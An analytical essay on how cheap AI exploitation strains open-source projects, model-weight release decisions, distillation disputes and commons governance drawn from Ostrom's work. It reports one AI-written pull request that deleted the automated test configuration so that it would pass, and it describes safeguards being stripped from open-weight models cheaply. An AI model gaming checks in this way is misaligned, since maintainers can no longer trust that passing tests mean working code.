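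AI affected every project, so the study has no comparison group, and its results include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024, they found no effect on pull requests but a significant one on issues, which makes their findings on issues unreliable. The overall merge rate also fell less than either group's, although the mix of contributors hardly changed, so the separate projections for the two groups are reported more precisely than the data justify.

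In a second study, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", the usual word for careless AI output. They found 1,786, and the monthly count rose from a handful in early 2025 to 342 in May 2026. Maintainers merged 11 of them and closed half of the rest within about six hours. The typical slop pull request changed only 37 lines.

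Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any labelled pull requests, and two of those projects accounted for 42 per cent of the total. Many projects reject such work without labelling it, so the true number is higher. The label is also a maintainer's judgement, and some contributors may have been beginners who wrote their own code. In 439 cases the maintainers gave no reason, and in 117 they said the pull request looked like AI. A beginner whose work they misjudged would have learned nothing from such a rejection.

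### What four projects closed

Curl restricted participation the least. Its author, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's bug bounty on 31 January 2026 to stop giving people a reason to invent flaws. The bounty had led to 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in payments since 2019. Anyone can still report a flaw privately, without payment. Curl also still accepts pull requests from anyone, because nobody spends time on one until it has passed 200 automated test jobs.

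ESLint, a tool that finds mistakes in JavaScript programs, also stopped paying outsiders for useful contributions in November 2026. It had paid them $51,180 since 2022, nearly half of it in 2025. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) explains that the team had decided not to pay for AI-generated work but could not identify it as models improved. Self-appointed monitors accused contributors of hiding their use of AI, and checking the accusations took time that the team wanted for other things. People can still contribute unpaid. ESLint's *AI Usage Policy* requires AI-generated pull requests to address a problem that the team has already agreed to fix.

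Curl's bounty had given people a reason to send false reports, whereas most of ESLint's first-time contributors had never heard of its pool. The money did bring some of them back, and a number eventually joined the team, so ending the pool is more likely to reduce the number of returning contributors than the number of new ones.

Rust's rules for its main repository, adopted in August 2026, depend on whether AI wrote the code. Contributors may use AI privately to ask questions or check their work without telling anyone. If AI wrote the change, the contributor must first find a reviewer willing to read it, and must also disclose the AI's role and include tests, according to Linuxiac's *Rust Adopts Official Policy for AI-Generated Contributions*. Reviewers may close submissions that break the rules but should direct their authors to a mentoring channel. The rules add no barrier for newcomers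 who write their own code.

The game engine Godot restricts newcomers whether or not they use AI. Godot (2026) announced on 30 June that anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before proposing a new feature or a major restructuring. They can still fix bugs and improve documentation without asking. A separate rule bars everyone from submitting substantial AI-written code, and autonomous agents are automatically banned.

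Complete bans on AI remain uncommon. Chiang cites a tracker that listed the policies of 221 prominent projects in November 2026. Of these projects, 24 banned AI-generated contributions and most of the others accepted them on conditions. But projects can now shut out strangers more easily. During 2026 GitHub began to let maintainers restrict pull requests, and later issues, to existing collaborators. Chiang worries more about the restriction on issues, because people who do not write code have few other ways to report that something is broken.

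### Where maintainers come from

Godot's maintainers say they found reviewing tedious but rewarding because their comments taught someone who might later join them, which doesn't happen when a contributor pastes the comments into a chatbot. *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, written for the 3D-graphics program Blender, similarly argues that teaching a new developer is worth the time even when the reviewer could have made the change faster alone, and that reviewers therefore need to know whether they are working with a person.

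Projects would lose very little code by excluding occasional contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of popular GitHub projects in which occasional contributors made up 49 per cent of all contributors but wrote under 2 per cent of the changes. However, later maintainers come from this group, and their loss would take years to appear.

Suppose a project has 20 maintainers and a tenth of them leave each year. Of 200 genuine newcomers a year, one in a hundred becomes a maintainer, so the number holds steady. A filter then turns away 30 per cent of the genuine newcomers along with the low-quality contributions. The project has 18 maintainers after three years and 16 after ten, and eventually levels off at 14. If the filter also reduces maintainers' workload enough that only 7 per cent leave each year, the project keeps all 20.

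Whether a restriction harms a project therefore depends on whether it keeps more maintainers than it loses in recruits, and nobody has measured both. Burnout does drive people out. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who said that several groups in a Python mentoring programme were taking a year off because of it. They still call shutting out newcomers a "rigidity trap", because it brings relief at once but a shortage of successors later.

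AI can also reduce the number of new contributors to a project that is open to everyone. Many projects set aside easy tasks, labelled "good first issues", for beginners to learn on. Mentors told Afroz and colleagues that contributors using AI were taking the simplest ones, which can leave beginners with fewer to learn on. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites organisers of community coding events, who say that maintainers now review unverified AI submissions during time they used to spend mentoring.

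### When AI contributions help

Some AI contributions are useful. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl, according to a Swedish report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to a Google figure cited by Zorz. Rust's maintainers welcome people who use AI to translate their messages, or to find error messages that would confuse a beginner.

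Maintainers gain most clearly when they run the agents themselves. Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, describes a 15-year-old WordPress plugin that he had almost stopped updating, with seven changes in 2023. Agents took over the chores, while he read every change and made the decisions. The asymmetry between writing and judging disappears here because the person who requests the code also has to review it. This helps the existing maintainer carry on but doesn't train a successor.

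Maintainers can also use AI to review contributions, with less certain results. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied projects that switched on GitHub's Copilot reviewer and found that it reduced maintainers' mental effort. Contributors sent more pull requests for a few months, then fewer than in the comparison group. They also delegated more of their pull requests to agents, and a larger share of pull requests failed.

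The 239 reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed did not treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. They wanted a limited, justified change, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. They were answering a questionnaire, though, and may be less patient when they have a long queue of changes to review.

### Whom each filter keeps out

Afroz and colleagues drew up 11 possible responses from interviews with maintainers and asked 229 practitioners how likely they were to adopt each. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for four of these responses and adds refundable deposits, which the survey did not cover.

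| Filter | Genuine newcomers it excludes | Who can still get junk through | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Those who cannot get their code to pass | Anyone whose agent retries until it passes | 73% |
| Explaining the change | Those who understand it but explain badly | Anyone whose AI can answer the questions | 67% |
| Disclosing AI use | Those who admit to it, where admission counts against them | Anyone who lies | 63% |
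| Vouching or proof of identity | Those who know nobody in the project | Anyone who has patiently earned trust | 39% |
| Refundable deposit | Those who cannot risk the money | Anyone who expects to gain more than the deposit | Not asked |

Automatic checks are popular because most projects already run them and they apply equally to every author. They show whether a change works, but not whether anyone wants it. They become a weaker filter as agents get better at passing them. Raskin and colleagues found one pull request that removed the configuration for the automatic tests to get it to pass.

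Disclosure rules mostly burden honest people. Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only 14 per cent of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied. According to LWN, when Stenberg added a question about AI use to curl's report form, three or four people said they had used it, and then everyone stopped saying so. ESLint contributors who admitted that AI had written their work gave up their payment, while those who hid it could still be paid. Rust's team knows that it cannot enforce all of its rules. It wants moderators to be able to act on what somebody did without having to prove intent, and it tells reviewers not to treat writing style as evidence.

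A deposit costs careless senders more than careful ones. If a project keeps $20 for each worthless report, someone whose reports are right 5 per cent of the time loses an average of $19 per report, and someone who is right 80 per cent of the time loses $4. Beginners who are unsure whether they have found a real fault would hesitate most, and $20 is a much larger sum in some countries than in others. According to LeadDev, Stenberg rejected the idea for curl as contrary to the philosophy of open source.

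Vouching protects reviewers' time, but Chiang warns against mistaking it for security. In two well-known attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from accounts that projects already trusted. Afroz and colleagues quote one person who suspected that some people build convincing GitHub histories to carry out such attacks later.

Asking contributors to explain their changes excludes few people who want to learn, since they would have to understand the project anyway. Afroz and colleagues think this understanding is harder to fake in a long discussion than in a single pull request, though they do not know how soon agents will be able to fake it that way. Questioning contributors also uses some of the reviewer time that the filter was meant to save.

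Limiting how much each person can send does not require judging anyone's honesty or skill. Since June 2026, GitHub has let projects cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, which would hardly affect a beginner with a single bug fix. But the 1,786 pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' collection came from 1,074 people, most of whom had sent only one, so even a cap of one open pull request per person would have stopped at most about four in ten.

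## Whether developers release model weights

Open-source maintainers who receive too many poor contributions can stop accepting them from strangers and still keep the code public. Companies that publish AI models seldom have this problem, because outsiders change their own copies and rarely send anything back. These companies have to decide whether to publish the weights at all, and they cannot take them back once published.

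### What a release gives away

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers and sells access. It sets the price, can close an account, and can alter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, sell access to it, or train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). Outsiders still may not be able to rebuild the model, because the weights do not include the training data. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, scored open-weight models from 0 to 1 on six points, including the licence and the disclosure of data. Every model got full marks for having published weights, but the average total was 0.76.

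In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A developer cannot switch off published weights, since people can copy and share them immediately. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, adds that people can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Unlike users of a flawed program, who want the repair, someone misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

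### The developer's calculation

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model the decision as a race in which companies care only about how far ahead or behind they are. Company i starts at position d_i and either releases its model (a_i = 1) or does not (a_i = 0). Releasing moves it forward by δ_i, because outsiders fix faults and good researchers want to join. It also moves each rival j forward by Δ_ij. The company's final position is

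μ_i = d_i + δ_i·a_i + Σ Δ_ji·a_j

where the sum runs over its rivals. Its payoff is this position minus that of its best-placed rival. A company therefore releases its model if its own gain exceeds the amount by which the release improves the best rival's position.

Suppose three companies stand at 100, 70 and 68, and releasing a model moves its owner forward by 3. If the leader releases its model and each rival gains 20, its lead shrinks from 30 to 13, so it keeps the model closed. If the second company releases a weaker model, the leader gains only 1 and the gap between them narrows from 30 to 28, so the second company releases even if the third gains 10. If the companies stood at 100, 99 and 98, the same release would lift the third company to 108 and leave the second 6 behind its best rival instead of 1. A company that releases its models while catching up can therefore lose its reason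 to do so once it has caught up.

The model leaves out money and gives no value to second place in itself. Mladenovic and colleagues measure social benefit by the total progress of all companies. One of their corollaries treats any stable outcome as the best, but this does not follow from their definitions. Every release that helps both its owner and its rivals adds to the total, so companies that worry about their lead release too little.

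*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) centers on revenue. A "generalist" owns a general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A "specialist" then adapts the model to a particular field, and the two split the revenue in a proportion they have negotiated. Greater openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper and shifts the cost of running the model to the specialist. By opening the model, the generalist gives up direct revenue in return for a better reputation. A regulator also sets an openness threshold and penalizes a generalist who stays below it.

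The better the original model, the more the generalist prefers to keep it closed. In the paper's formulas, the size of the specialist's improvement depends on openness and the revenue split, not on the original model's performance. Opening a strong model therefore brings the same improvement as opening a weak one, but the generalist gives up much more revenue, so a larger penalty is needed to make it open the model. With a threshold halfway along the scale, a generalist who would keep all the revenue from a closed model, and the paper's values for reputation and running costs, a penalty of about 0.85 is enough to make the generalist open a model with a performance of 1, but a model with a performance of 5 needs a penalty of about 4.5. If the penalty is smaller, the generalist pays it and keeps the model closed.

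Qiu and colleagues observe the same pattern in practice, for example when Google publishes weaker models but keeps its strongest ones private. Their result depends partly on the assumption that the cost of releasing a model rises with its performance. The game also has only two players, so it doesn't include anyone who might copy the generalist or misuse the model.

Neither model shows how large the gains from release are. Jamison and Yu tried to estimate them from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, using 95 models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team had published by October 2025. They counted how many developers built on each model every month. Models that were more open attracted more developers, but the effect of openness shrank as quality rose. They estimate that it turns negative at a quality of about 0.43, on a scale where the median model scored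 0.17 and the best 0.58. One possible reason is that few people have the hardware to run the strongest models.

Each additional hundred outside developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of the owner's next model, though this estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant. Jamison and Yu also found that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its current cost. They conclude that companies publish their weights mainly for later gains, because outside developers' data, experiments and fault reports help improve the next model.

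Nobody can observe the cost of openness directly, so Jamison and Yu chose the cost that best fitted the companies' actual choices, assuming that each adopter was worth 2.5 units to the owner. With that cost fixed, they then estimated an adopter's value at only 0.03. They tried repeating the steps until the assumed and estimated values agreed, but the calculation was unstable. The result therefore depends on companies having chosen sensibly and on a cost derived from an assumption that the later estimate contradicts. A company that released models because of state subsidies, or to make customers dependent on it, could produce similar data.

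In all three models, a developer's return comes from users and outside programmers and does not grow with the number of other developers who publish. So when one company closes its models, the others have little direct reason to follow, unlike in the threshold model, where each withdrawal reduces the reward for everyone who still shares. They may even have more reason to stay open, since customers who want a model they can run themselves have fewer to choose from.

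### Copying by rivals

Copying a model harms its developer, and keeping the weights private does not prevent copying by distillation, which needs only the model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also acknowledges that developers routinely and legitimately distill their own models to make smaller versions. In June the company accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. By September it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of them in the one it attributed to Alibaba, according to Syzov's (2026) Ukrainian report on Anthropic's findings.

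In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory that names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek extracted. OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

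China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). After Anthropic's June accusation, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Both articles appeared in the state-run Global Times.

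A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu criticises both sides. It describes the Chinese founders as politically foolish, but also accuses Anthropic of using "distillation attack" for three different acts: breaking a contract about the use of a model's answers, opening accounts under false identities, and secretly forwarding customers' requests abroad. The last two would be wrong even if no one trained a model on the results. The first is a commercial dispute, and companies that trained on other people's writing without asking are in a weak position to complain about it.

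The US agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled even includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to use and modify. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a copy improved, since some answers teach a model far more than others. Both the accusers and the accused have commercial or national interests in the dispute. The account records that Anthropic describes are strong evidence of large-scale copying, but the agencies' claim that it was the core of Chinese development is harder to judge.

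Developers have responded by withholding their models' reasoning as well as the weights. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a rival can use it to teach its own model to reason. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model as early as September 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the reasoning removes a detailed record that could help customers find mistakes and outside researchers notice misbehaviour. The three agencies also advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. An honest customer mistaken for a copier would then get worse answers without knowing why.

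Distillation weakens the case for keeping weights private because it already gives rivals some of what they would gain from a release. In the race model, suppose distillation gives the leader's rivals 18 of the 20 units they would get from a release, so the leader is only 12 ahead if it stays closed. Releasing the weights would give its best rival just 2 more units and the leader 3, increasing the lead to 13. A leader that can stop distillation has an incentive to keep its weights private, which may be why companies put so much effort into detecting distillation.

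The accused companies publish many of their own weights, so distillation has probably moved some abilities from closed models into open ones. In this case, cheaper exploitation has added to the commons. If the American defences succeed, the supply of strong open-weight models could shrink even though their publishers are as willing to share as before.

### Misuse by others

Developers who train their models to refuse dangerous requests cannot enforce those refusals after releasing the weights. The House committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from a strong Chinese model, made by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), at a few thousand dollars of computing. In September 2026 an American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST, a US standards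 agency, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks.

The committees also cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes its model weights and also sells online access to its models, so the break-ins are evidence against publishing weights only if the attacker needed a downloaded copy.

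An invented example shows why a developer may release a model anyway. Suppose publishing now is worth 6 units to the developer, but there is a one-in-five chance that criminals will use the model to do 26 units of damage to other people. Three months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous but would reduce the benefit of publishing to 5 units. When the damage to others is included, publishing now is worth 0.8 units on average, while testing first and publishing only if the model is safe is worth 4. But the developer bears none of the damage, so it publishes now, gaining 6 units instead of the 5 at most that it would gain by testing first.

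A developer may bear some of the damage through lawsuits, regulation or a bad reputation, but these reach a foreign company less easily. The harm from a release also depends on what is already public, since the first model with certain abilities can help criminals much more than a second one with the same abilities. Developers of the strongest open-weight models therefore have the most influence over misuse but, as long as they face no penalty, hardly any private reason to withhold the weights.

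Most of the pressure has come from governments. In the month before July 2026, officials in Beijing met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The Straits Times, which carried the Reuters report, says the restrictions might apply only to future models and might never take effect. In May, Chinese legal experts had suggested that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to register them, more advanced technology should undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models should stay private or inside China. Officials worried about American use of Mythos against China and about theft of Chinese technology, so they were more concerned with national security than with foreign victims of Chinese models.

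### From Bostrom's analysis to the present arguments

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out many of these issues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), when most leading laboratories still published their research and OpenAI had just made openness part of its name. He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, because free software reaches more people at almost no cost. He thought companies would still have reasons to do research, since they would have a head start in using their own ideas, could sell related services, and would attract researchers who want to publish.

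Bostrom was more worried about the long term. If everyone has the same methods, more developers will be close to the lead when someone builds an AI far more capable than people. Suppose that making such a system safe takes six months after everything else is ready. A developer two years ahead can do that work and stay in front, but one whose rivals are a month behind would lose its lead to somebody less careful. The same problem arises if safety makes the system slower. Bostrom therefore thought that sharing safety techniques and goals was probably good, but that sharing code, science and perhaps capabilities could make the race more dangerous.

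He also gave the main argument for openness, which is that it makes it harder for a small group to seize the benefits of advanced AI. He did not think having many AI systems would make people safe, because laboratories that share code may also share its flaws.

Bostrom wrote about sharing code and ideas, which leaves computing power and data as the main differences between competitors. Publishing weights also shares the results of that computing power and data. This makes what people can do with AI more equal, although few have the resources to train the next model. Zhipu's model gives a rough measure of how close the race has become, since it suggests that Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview kept comparable hacking abilities from the public for about five months, less than the six months in Bostrom's example.

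People who favour publishing weights now make a similar argument about power, and events in June 2026 support it. One government's order cut off Anthropic's customers worldwide, but it would not have affected anyone running their own copy of a model. But the benefit goes mainly to organisations that can afford the hardware. Jamison and Yu note that many users cannot run the better models on their own machines.

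Supporters also argue that publishing weights lets outsiders check a model for faults, as they can with public source code. Weights are much harder to read than code, since no one can tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. That is a good reason to be careful about using them, but a poor argument against publishing weights, because the same hidden behaviour would be harder to find in a closed model.

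The argument from competition has the clearest evidence. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, all use Chinese open-weight models, and the committees found that businesses choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and its assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees see a danger of dependence and compare these models with Huawei's network equipment, which the United States later paid billions to remove. Unlike a buyer of equipment that needs its maker's support, a company that already has a copy of a model can keep using it, though it would still depend on China for a better one.

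### Who has moved which way

Few developers moved consistently towards openness or away from it in 2025 and 2026.

| | Towards release | Towards closure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers | Published models close to the leading American ones, at much lower prices | New licences make some large commercial users negotiate separate terms |
| OpenAI | Published GPT-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019 | Keeps its strongest models and their full reasoning private |
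| Meta | Published the Llama 4 models in April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that it would have to be careful about what it released |
| Anthropic | No release of its main models' weights | Limits access to Mythos and shows only summaries of reasoning |
| Chinese government | Called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence | Discussed limits on foreign access |
| US government and Congress | Promoted American open-weight models | Ordered limits on foreign use of Fable and Mythos, since lifted for Fable |

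American politicians have reacted to China's open-weight models mainly by asking for more American ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill that advanced in September would promote American models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans also urged President Trump to back low-cost American models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance, so OpenAI's and Meta's releases had evidently fallen short.

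*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the committees' 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The committees thus accept openness as a way to win customers and object mainly to who provides it. Their recommendations would do less to prevent misuse, even if they succeeded, because criminals could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too.

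### Exploitation or ordinary profit

The leading American companies kept the weights of their best models private well before the distillation accusations of 2026, so the alleged copying cannot explain that decision. They had a product that customers would pay for, and publishing the weights would have let anyone sell the same service. This fits the prediction by Qiu and colleagues that stronger models stay closed. Copying better explains hidden reasoning, identity checks and limits on access, since these protect a model that is already private. Even then the motive is partly commercial, because a company hides its model's reasoning to keep rivals from selling something similar.

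The new Chinese licences are aimed at customers more than at copiers. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. When customers run their own copies, the developer also cannot see how they use the model, and it gets their improvements only if they publish them. Hugging Face records only what people share there, so this private use is missing from Jamison and Yu's data and adds little to the later gains their explanation depends on. The House committees say that Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support. Charging large users is an ordinary way to reduce such losses, and any company offering a free product might do it even if AI had not made copying cheaper.

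Profit and fear of copying are hard to separate as reasons for withholding weights near the frontier, because a better model is worth more both to customers and to rivals who want to copy it. Jamison and Yu estimated a separate cost of being close to the frontier at almost zero, but they attribute this to the overlap between a model's quality and its closeness to the frontier. A Chinese developer overtaking the American companies would be a cleaner test. If it stopped publishing weights while its older models were still earning it little, and before rivals had begun to copy the new one, profit would be the likelier reason. The test would not work if Beijing had ordered the decision.

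## Rules, penalties and subsidies that keep people sharing

The Chinese government may yet decide whether Chinese companies can publish model weights. Most mathematicians and volunteer programmers have no such authority over them, so to keep sharing as exploitation gets cheaper, they mostly have to make and enforce their own rules. The best evidence on whether people can do this comes from communities that share water, forests, grazing land and fish.

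### Ostrom's eight principles

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared commons that had lasted with others that had failed. The lasting commons had different rules, but those rules shared eight general features, which she called design principles. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists irrigation districts, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests among the lasting commons, many of them centuries old.

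*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 91 later studies and 77 individual cases. In the table, a case supports a principle if the commons succeeded with it or failed without it, and counts against the principle if the commons failed with it or succeeded without it.

| Principle | What it requires | Cases for / against |
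|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource, and where the resource ends | 53 / 10 for users, 29 / 13 for the resource |
| Rules that fit | Rules suit local conditions, and people benefit in proportion to what they put in | 25 / 5 for conditions, 20 / 2 for proportion |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 36 / 13 |
| Monitoring | Somebody checks on users, and the monitors are users or answer to them | 50 / 13 for checking, 35 / 3 for answering to users |
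| Graduated penalties | Penalties start small and grow with the offence | 25 / 11 |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 / 10 |
| Right to organise | Governments do not challenge the users' own rules | 35 / 16 |
| Nested organisation | Large systems divide the work between several levels | 34 / 17 |

Each principle has at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. The evidence is strongest for having monitors who are users or answer to them. Of 28 commons with such monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 with other monitors. In one Nepalese forest, households paid two guards and supervised their work. In another, local authorities paid the guards, and people had begun to cut too much timber.

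The condition of a resource can also affect which rules a community adopts. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards once they notice damage. Cox and colleagues relied on each author's judgment of whether a principle applied, and many authors did not mention every principle, so the result on proportional benefits rests on only 22 cases. The principles are a useful checklist, but the review is not enough to predict what would happen if a community adopted one of them.

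### From pastures to knowledge

Some principles apply to knowledge almost unchanged. The rule that benefits should match contributions is close to the reciprocal return in the threshold model. The mathematicians' advisory group practised a form of collective choice when it collected over 600 replies before writing its conditions for AI laboratories.

Boundaries and monitoring are much harder. Nobody can see who is searching a public program for flaws on a computer at home, the way villagers can see whose cow is on the pasture. Graduated penalties depend on both, since a community cannot fine someone it cannot identify or expel a criminal who never joined.

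Open-source programmers have often done without Ostrom's principles. Mitchell (2020), in *Common-Pool Pushovers*, complains that people who cite Ostrom in support of open source reverse her first principle by treating membership as a matter of feeling welcome. *Resilient open commons*, a blog post from the company Tidelift, adds that hardly anyone has monitored or enforced open source's few rules, such as copyleft. Open source grew anyway, probably because a reader who breaks the rules leaves the code intact for everyone else. But a reader can still harm others if the code can be used to attack its users.

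Boundaries become practical again when they protect a resource that can run out. A project that limits pull requests but keeps its code public protects its reviewers' time, much as a fishing village protects its fish. Such a boundary has to be artificial, and Tufts University's *Design principles for commons* gives enrolment lists and website passwords as examples.

Legal scholars Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017), in *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, describe the boundaries of knowledge as "built rather than found". People build them through secrecy, through the physical objects that hold the knowledge, and through laws such as patents. The scholars' Governing Knowledge Commons framework adapts Ostrom's method of studying commons to resources that people must create before they can share them. It is a list of questions for case studies, covering what a community pools and where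 it comes from, who the members are, how open the commons is to each kind of member and to the public, who makes decisions, and which benefits and harms reach outsiders. The framework makes no predictions, but it lets researchers compare a genome database with Wikipedia.

In *Governing Knowledge Commons*, Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison reviewed 26 case studies, 15 of them medical, and found that many of the difficulties had little to do with free riding. Researchers on a rare disease had to co-operate because no single hospital saw enough patients. Other groups struggled to agree on definitions and data formats, or to divide credit and funding. Cheaper exploitation may therefore matter less to a community whose members cannot do the work alone. But the case studies all date from before AI made exploitation cheap, so they cannot show how such groups would respond to it.

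The history of the aeroplane shows that a commons can close without any fall in the exploitation cost. Meyer (2013) describes in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* how early experimenters shared their findings through publications, clubs, letters and visits, and treated the hundreds of aeronautical patents issued before 1900 as another source of information. Public flights in 1908 started an industry, and patents then became important to competing manufacturers. In the threshold model, the private advantage of withholding had risen, which a rule protecting sharers from exploitation would not have addressed.

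### How rules change the sharer's payoff

A rule can increase what sharers receive, make exploitation of their work less likely, or reduce the damage it does. In the threshold model, with the exploitation cost at 5, sharing is worthwhile only if at least 70 per cent of the community shares. The next table changes one value at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Rule | Example | New tipping threshold |
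|---|---|---|
| Credit, corrections and help for sharers | The return if everyone shares rises from 10 to 12.5 | 56% |
| Penalties for exploiters who are easy to catch | One in five pays a fine of 10 | 54% |
| Penalties for exploiters who are hard to catch | One in a hundred pays a fine of 10 | 69% |
| Funding or insurance | The damage falls from 8 to 4 | 50% |

The cost a penalty adds to exploitation depends on how many exploiters have to pay it. If one exploiter in five pays a fine of 10, the average cost of exploitation rises by 2, from 5 to 7. If only one in a hundred pays, it rises by only 0.1. Credit and funding avoid this enforcement problem because they go to the people who share, whose names are usually on the work.

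Insurance and money for repairs both reduce a company's losses from sharing, but repairing flaws also protects its customers. Insurance compensates the company after a break-in but does not get the customers' data back, and a fully insured company has less reason to prevent the next break-in.

### Who pays to punish

Enforcing penalties also burdens the people who do it. Those who contribute to the shared work but leave enforcement to others still benefit from it, and the standard name for them is second-order free riders, used in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017).

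Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, compared fining free riders with shutting them out. In their main example, people meet in groups of five, each contributor pays 1 into a pool, and the pool triples before the group divides it equally. Under fining, a lone enforcer among four free riders pays to punish them and changes nothing. Even when most people contribute, contributors who do not enforce earn slightly more than enforcers whenever a free rider turns up. So the enforcers dwindle, and free riders eventually take over.

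Exclusion works much better in the model. A lone excluder who shuts out four free riders keeps the whole pool of 3, for a gain of 2 before the cost of excluding them. If that cost is less than 0.5 per free rider, the excluder comes out ahead of the free riders, who get nothing, and exclusion can spread from a single person.

The excluder gains because fewer people divide the pool, so the result applies only to the parts of a knowledge commons that people divide, such as reviewers' time. When a project bars someone who sends junk, everyone else's submissions get read sooner. Sasaki and Uchida also assume that enforcers can spot free riders with little or no effort. They note that if checking takes a lot of effort, contributors who leave it to others do better than those who check, and full co-operation is no longer stable. ESLint's team had this problem when it tried to find out which contributors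 were hiding their use of AI.

A community can instead pay for enforcement in advance, as a town pays for its police. *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2017) simulated individual and pooled versions of both fines and exclusion. Exclusion beat fines in both versions. Individual excluders did best when contributors could refuse to pay for enforcement without consequences. When the enforcers also shut out those who refused, pooled exclusion drove out every other strategy. People seem willing to accept such an arrangement. In the laboratory experiment in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most participants chose a paid enforcer if it also punished those who did not pay for it, even though the enforcer cost them money when nobody cheated.

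GitHub does some of this for open source by letting projects limit what outsiders can send. Maintainers don't have to pay for the service, so none of them can leave the others to cover its cost. But GitHub answers to its owner, Microsoft, rather than to the maintainers, and Cox and colleagues found the strongest support for monitors who answer to users.

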